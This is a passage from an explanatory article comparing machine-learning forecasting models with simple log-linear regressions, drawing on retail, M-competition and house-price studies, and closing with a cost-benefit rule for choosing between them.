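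However, the saving is smaller than it looks, because the business still needs a benchmark. Data leakage may inflate published scores, so the business should test the pretrained model against that benchmark on its own recent data. It could fit the regression to a sample of a few hundred series and use the pretrained model for the rest if that model does at least as well on the sample.

### Ties that hide a gain

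Two models can have the same average error even if one is much more accurate when accuracy matters most. Hewage and colleagues' data covered 55 products in 75 U.S. shops. Their benchmark estimated a product's normal sales and added its average increase during past promotions. LightGBM also used the size of the discount and whether the shop had displayed or advertised the product.

| Weeks | Benchmark | LightGBM |
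|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| Promotion | 0.98 | 0.69 |
| Just after a promotion | 0.26 | 0.28 |

*Mean absolute scaled error over the last 26 weeks.*

If one week in ten had a promotion and the rest were normal, both models would average 0.74. A retailer who saw only that tie and kept the benchmark would miss a 30% reduction in error during promotions, when empty shelves are most expensive. The figures for the weeks just after promotions are less useful, because the researchers identified those weeks partly from actual sales, which a shop would not know in advance.

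This objection is sound, but researchers can misuse it. A researcher who divides the test data into 20 groups after seeing the results will probably find one in which the complex model did well by luck. Researchers should choose the important cases before the test, using only information available when the forecast is made. A promotion calendar identifies promotion weeks in advance, but "weeks with unexpectedly high sales" can only be identified afterward, and testing on them would favor any model that tends to forecast too high.

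### From the first M competition to M5

Simple methods' lead over the average complex entrant shrank across the first three M competitions, which are named after the forecaster Spyros Makridakis. Green and Armstrong calculated that the lead was 34% in the first competition, published in 1982, 27% in the second and less than 1% in the third, known as M3 and published in 2000. They suggest that entrants had learned which complex methods failed badly and stopped submitting them.

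Machine learning still did poorly on the M3 data in 2018, when Makridakis and coauthors compared ten machine-learning methods with eight statistical ones on 1,045 monthly series. For forecasts one month ahead, the only statistical method that the best machine-learning method beat was the seasonally adjusted naive forecast. But each network was trained on a single series, sometimes with fewer than 100 observations, whereas the 2022 study trained deep networks on all the series together.

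| Method | 1 month ahead | 18 months ahead | Average, 1 to 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive, seasonally adjusted | 10.65 | 16.56 | 12.71 |
| Best network trained on single series | 7.92 | 16.82 | 12.09 |
| Exponential smoothing | 8.24 | 15.63 | 11.17 |
| Exponential smoothing and ARIMA combined | 7.91 | 15.07 | 10.97 |
| Best type of deep network, 50 copies | 8.05 | 15.16 | 11.25 |
| Four types of deep network, 200 copies | 8.55 | 13.81 | 10.41 |

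*Symmetric percentage error, which divides each absolute error by the average of the forecast and the outcome.*

The 200 networks had an average error 5.1% lower than the statistical combination, but their one-month-ahead forecasts were 8.1% worse. No single type of deep network beat plain exponential smoothing on average, so much of the gain came from combining different types. About 75 networks would have given similar accuracy with roughly a third of the computation.

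Makridakis and colleagues also tested a single linear regression, trained on many series at once, on all 3,003 M3 series. Its average error was 16.99, worse than the naive forecast's 15.46. The deep networks' average error was 12.27, which is 28% below the regression's but only 5.9% below the statistical combination's. The regression was a poor benchmark in this test. Makridakis and colleagues note that some of the other statistical models, unlike the regression, could represent trends and seasonal effects that multiply the level of a series. Taking logarithms might have given the regression the same ability.

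M4, in 2018, was the first of these competitions whose winning entry used machine learning. Most pure machine-learning methods still did worse than statistical ones, but the winner combined exponential smoothing with a neural network, and the runner-up used machine learning to weight several statistical forecasts. In M5, the 2020 contest on Walmart's sales, the leading methods no longer needed a statistical component. Hobor, Brčić and colleagues (2025) note in *Comparative Analysis of Modern Machine Learning Models for Retail Sales Forecasting* that combinations of LightGBM models beat deep networks, including those from Amazon's forecasting team.

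### Brand sales and house values

*Forecasting own brand sales* (Li, Fok and Franses, 2019) is the best of these studies for a direct test against a log-linear regression. It forecasts next week's sales of 169 brands in one U.S. shop. Its benchmark regresses the logarithm of sales on the brand's past sales, price, promotions and the season. The rival models could also use the prices, promotions and past sales of competing brands. The study corrects every model's forecasts for retransformation.

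| Method | Average percentage error | Brands with lower absolute error than the benchmark | Minutes for all brands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-linear benchmark | 24.1% | – | 5 |
| Log-linear, with averages of competitors' data | 23.9% | 88 | 16 |
| Elastic net | 22.9% | 130 | 30 |
| Boosted trees | 22.8% | 91 | 2,651 |
| Random forest | 21.5% | 108 | 276 |

The forest's average error was 11% lower than the benchmark's. The elastic net achieved nearly half of that improvement, and it is still a log-linear regression, with a penalty that combines those of ridge regression and the lasso. The forest's more flexible form explains at most the remaining 6%, because the forest also used promotion variables with fewer than five different values, which the linear models left out. Li and colleagues think these variables help explain the forest's success with rarely promoted products, such as razors.

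The elastic net was the safer choice, since it improved on the benchmark for 130 brands. The random forest improved on it for 108 by absolute error and only 89 by squared error. But the lasso, another penalized regression, had an average error of 567% for one brand of mayonnaise because it made an extremely high forecast early in the test, when an input was far outside its previous range. A log-linear regression extends its line to such values and then exponentiates the result. A random forest averages past outcomes, so it cannot forecast a logarithm higher than any in its training data.

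The house-price study also used a log-linear benchmark, but tested the models on other homes rather than later dates. The forest's mean squared error was 6% lower than the linear regression's, and combining several methods reduced the error by 7%. The forest's gain varied greatly with the value of the home.

| Homes, by actual value | Linear regression | Random forest | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
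| Lowest fifth | 2.180 | 2.105 | 3% |
| Second fifth | 0.247 | 0.189 | 23% |
| Middle fifth | 0.203 | 0.148 | 27% |
| Fourth fifth | 0.203 | 0.167 | 18% |
| Highest fifth | 0.515 | 0.517 | 0% |

*Mean squared error of the logarithm of value.*

The cheapest homes account for about 65% of the regression's total squared error, so the overall figure mostly reflects a group that neither model predicts well. The middle rows can also mislead, because they group homes by actual value, which nobody knows before making a prediction. A model that pulls every prediction toward the average will look good on mid-priced homes and bad on extreme ones. The forest did no worse than the regression at either end, which suggests that at least part of its advantage is real.

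Hobor and colleagues report a much larger gap, but they did not test a regression. They forecast daily sales of hygiene products in 446 shops in southeastern Europe. XGBoost, another program for boosted trees, had a root mean square error of 4.83 in its best setup, against 7.13 for the best neural network in any setup and 12.02 for a forecast of average sales. The trees forecast one day ahead using all the data up to the day before, while the networks forecast 182 days at once. The networks did no better when they also forecast step by step, but a retailer planning half a year ahead would not have the daily sales data that the trees used. In one setting, two different networks also have identical scores on all eight measures, which suggests a mistake in the results.

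### What the wins have in common

Complex models have done best when they could learn from many related series. A network trained on 100 months of one product's sales has too little data to learn how seasons or promotions affect sales, but a thousand products provide many examples. Pooling series is not enough without a suitable model, as the linear regression trained on many M3 series showed.

The successful models also had many inputs whose effects depend on one another. A discount may raise sales more if the product is on display, or less if a competitor has a discount too. An analyst can add a few such interactions to a regression, but 150 house characteristics have 11,175 possible pairs. Mullainathan and Spiess used 10,000 homes for fitting, so least squares cannot estimate all the interactions at once. A penalized regression can be fitted with all of them, while a forest searches for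 useful combinations as it grows each tree.

These conditions are partly a guess, because few of the studies varied them one at a time. In both Li's and Hewage's comparisons, the complex models had information that the benchmark lacked. A better experiment would give a penalized log-linear regression the same pooled data and inputs, then add the most plausible interactions. If the forest still forecast more accurately, its flexibility would be the likely reason.

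### Combining the regression with a complex model

A forecaster can use more than one model, most simply by averaging their forecasts. Averaging Log-HAR with a small foundation model gave slightly better forecasts than either alone. Equal weights are a sensible start. Green and Armstrong cite a study of school revenues in which a more elaborate way of combining forecasts raised the error from 5.5% to 10.7%.

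If there is enough data to estimate weights, the estimates should use predictions on data that was not used to fit the models. Mullainathan and Spiess fitted each model on seven eighths of the training data, predicted the remaining eighth, and repeated this until they had a prediction for every home. They then regressed actual values on these predictions to find the weights. If they had used predictions for the homes used to fit the models, the forest would have received far too much weight, because its R² of 85% on those homes was misleadingly high.

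Another option is to let a network correct the regression. The forecaster first fits the regression, then trains the network to predict its errors:

log forecast = regression's forecast + network's correction

If the regression's errors contain no pattern the network can learn, the network's correction should stay near zero and the final forecast will be close to the regression's. A correction of 0.1 on the log scale raises the forecast by about 10.5%, so an analyst can see how much the network changed the forecast, even without understanding why. The forecaster can also give the regression's forecast to the network as an input, which lets the network adjust it more freely. In both cases, the regression forecasts used to train the network should come from a rolling-origin evaluation. Otherwise, the network will be trained on smaller errors than the regression makes in use.

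A third approach uses the linear forecast most of the time. In *AALF* ("almost always linear forecasting"), Jakobs and Liebig (2024) paired a linear autoregression with a deep network. On past data, they marked the occasions when the linear model was more accurate. If these fell short of a chosen quota, such as 80% of forecasts, they added the occasions when using the linear model added the least error. They then trained a classifier to recognize the marked occasions from recent values, the difference between the two forecasts and the models' latest errors.

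On six collections with more than 3,500 series in total, a perfect selector, which chooses the more accurate forecast each time with hindsight, rarely had to use the network for more than 10% to 15% of forecasts to match the network's accuracy. But hindsight reduces error even when neither model is predictably better. With two equally accurate forecasts whose errors are independent and normal, choosing this way would cut the mean squared error by 64%.

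The trained classifiers did less well. With the highest quotas for the linear model, they did worse than existing ways of choosing between models. With a quota of 60% or 70%, they performed about as well as two popular alternatives, and with 50% they did better than those two but still worse than a third alternative. The method also saves no computing, since both models have to make every forecast before the classifier chooses. Its benefit is that people can understand more of the forecasts.

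With a better regression, the network might be needed less often. For hourly pedestrian counts, the linear model received only the last 24 hours of data, which is too little to reproduce a weekly cycle.

### Weighing error against cost

For a business, the decision comes down to whether the errors a complex model removes are worth more than the model costs. Let n be the number of forecasts a year, d the reduction in average absolute error, v the cost of one unit of error and C the extra yearly cost of the complex model. C includes staff time, computing, checks and a share of the development cost. If some forecasts matter more than others, the business should calculate the saving for each group and add them up. The complex model is worth using if

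Σ n × d × v > C

Suppose a retailer makes 90,000 forecasts a year for normal weeks and 10,000 for promotions. The complex model's error is half a unit larger than the regression's in normal weeks and 10 units smaller in promotions. Each unit of error costs $0.20 in a normal week and $0.50 in a promotion. The complex model therefore loses $9,000 in normal weeks and saves $50,000 in promotions, so it is worth using if it costs less than $41,000 a year. Since the retailer knows its promotions in advance, it can use the regression in normal weeks and the complex model only for promotions, without a classifier to choose between them. That raises the limit to $50,000.

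Makridakis and colleagues think two weeks of training is probably prohibitive for everyday forecasting. If a computer costs $1 an hour, training the 200 networks every month and tuning them once a year would cost about $11,400 a year. Spread over 1,045 series, that is 91 cents per series per month, before staff costs. A 5% smaller error could easily be worth that for a product sold nationally, but seldom for one item in one shop. The delay is also a problem for anyone who needs daily forecasts, although more computers can shorten it.

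The hardest number to know is d, because a test gives only an estimate. If the business tried many models and kept the best, the estimate is likely to be too high, so the business should test that model again on new data. How cautious to be then depends on how easily the business can reverse its decision. For a cheap trial that it can stop after a month, the middle of the confidence interval for d is a reasonable guide. The lower end would be wiser if the business is replacing a whole planning system.

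If the complex model is cheaper overall, C is negative and the burden of proof shifts to supporters of the regression, who must show that its lower errors, or the value of being able to explain its forecasts, are worth the extra expense.
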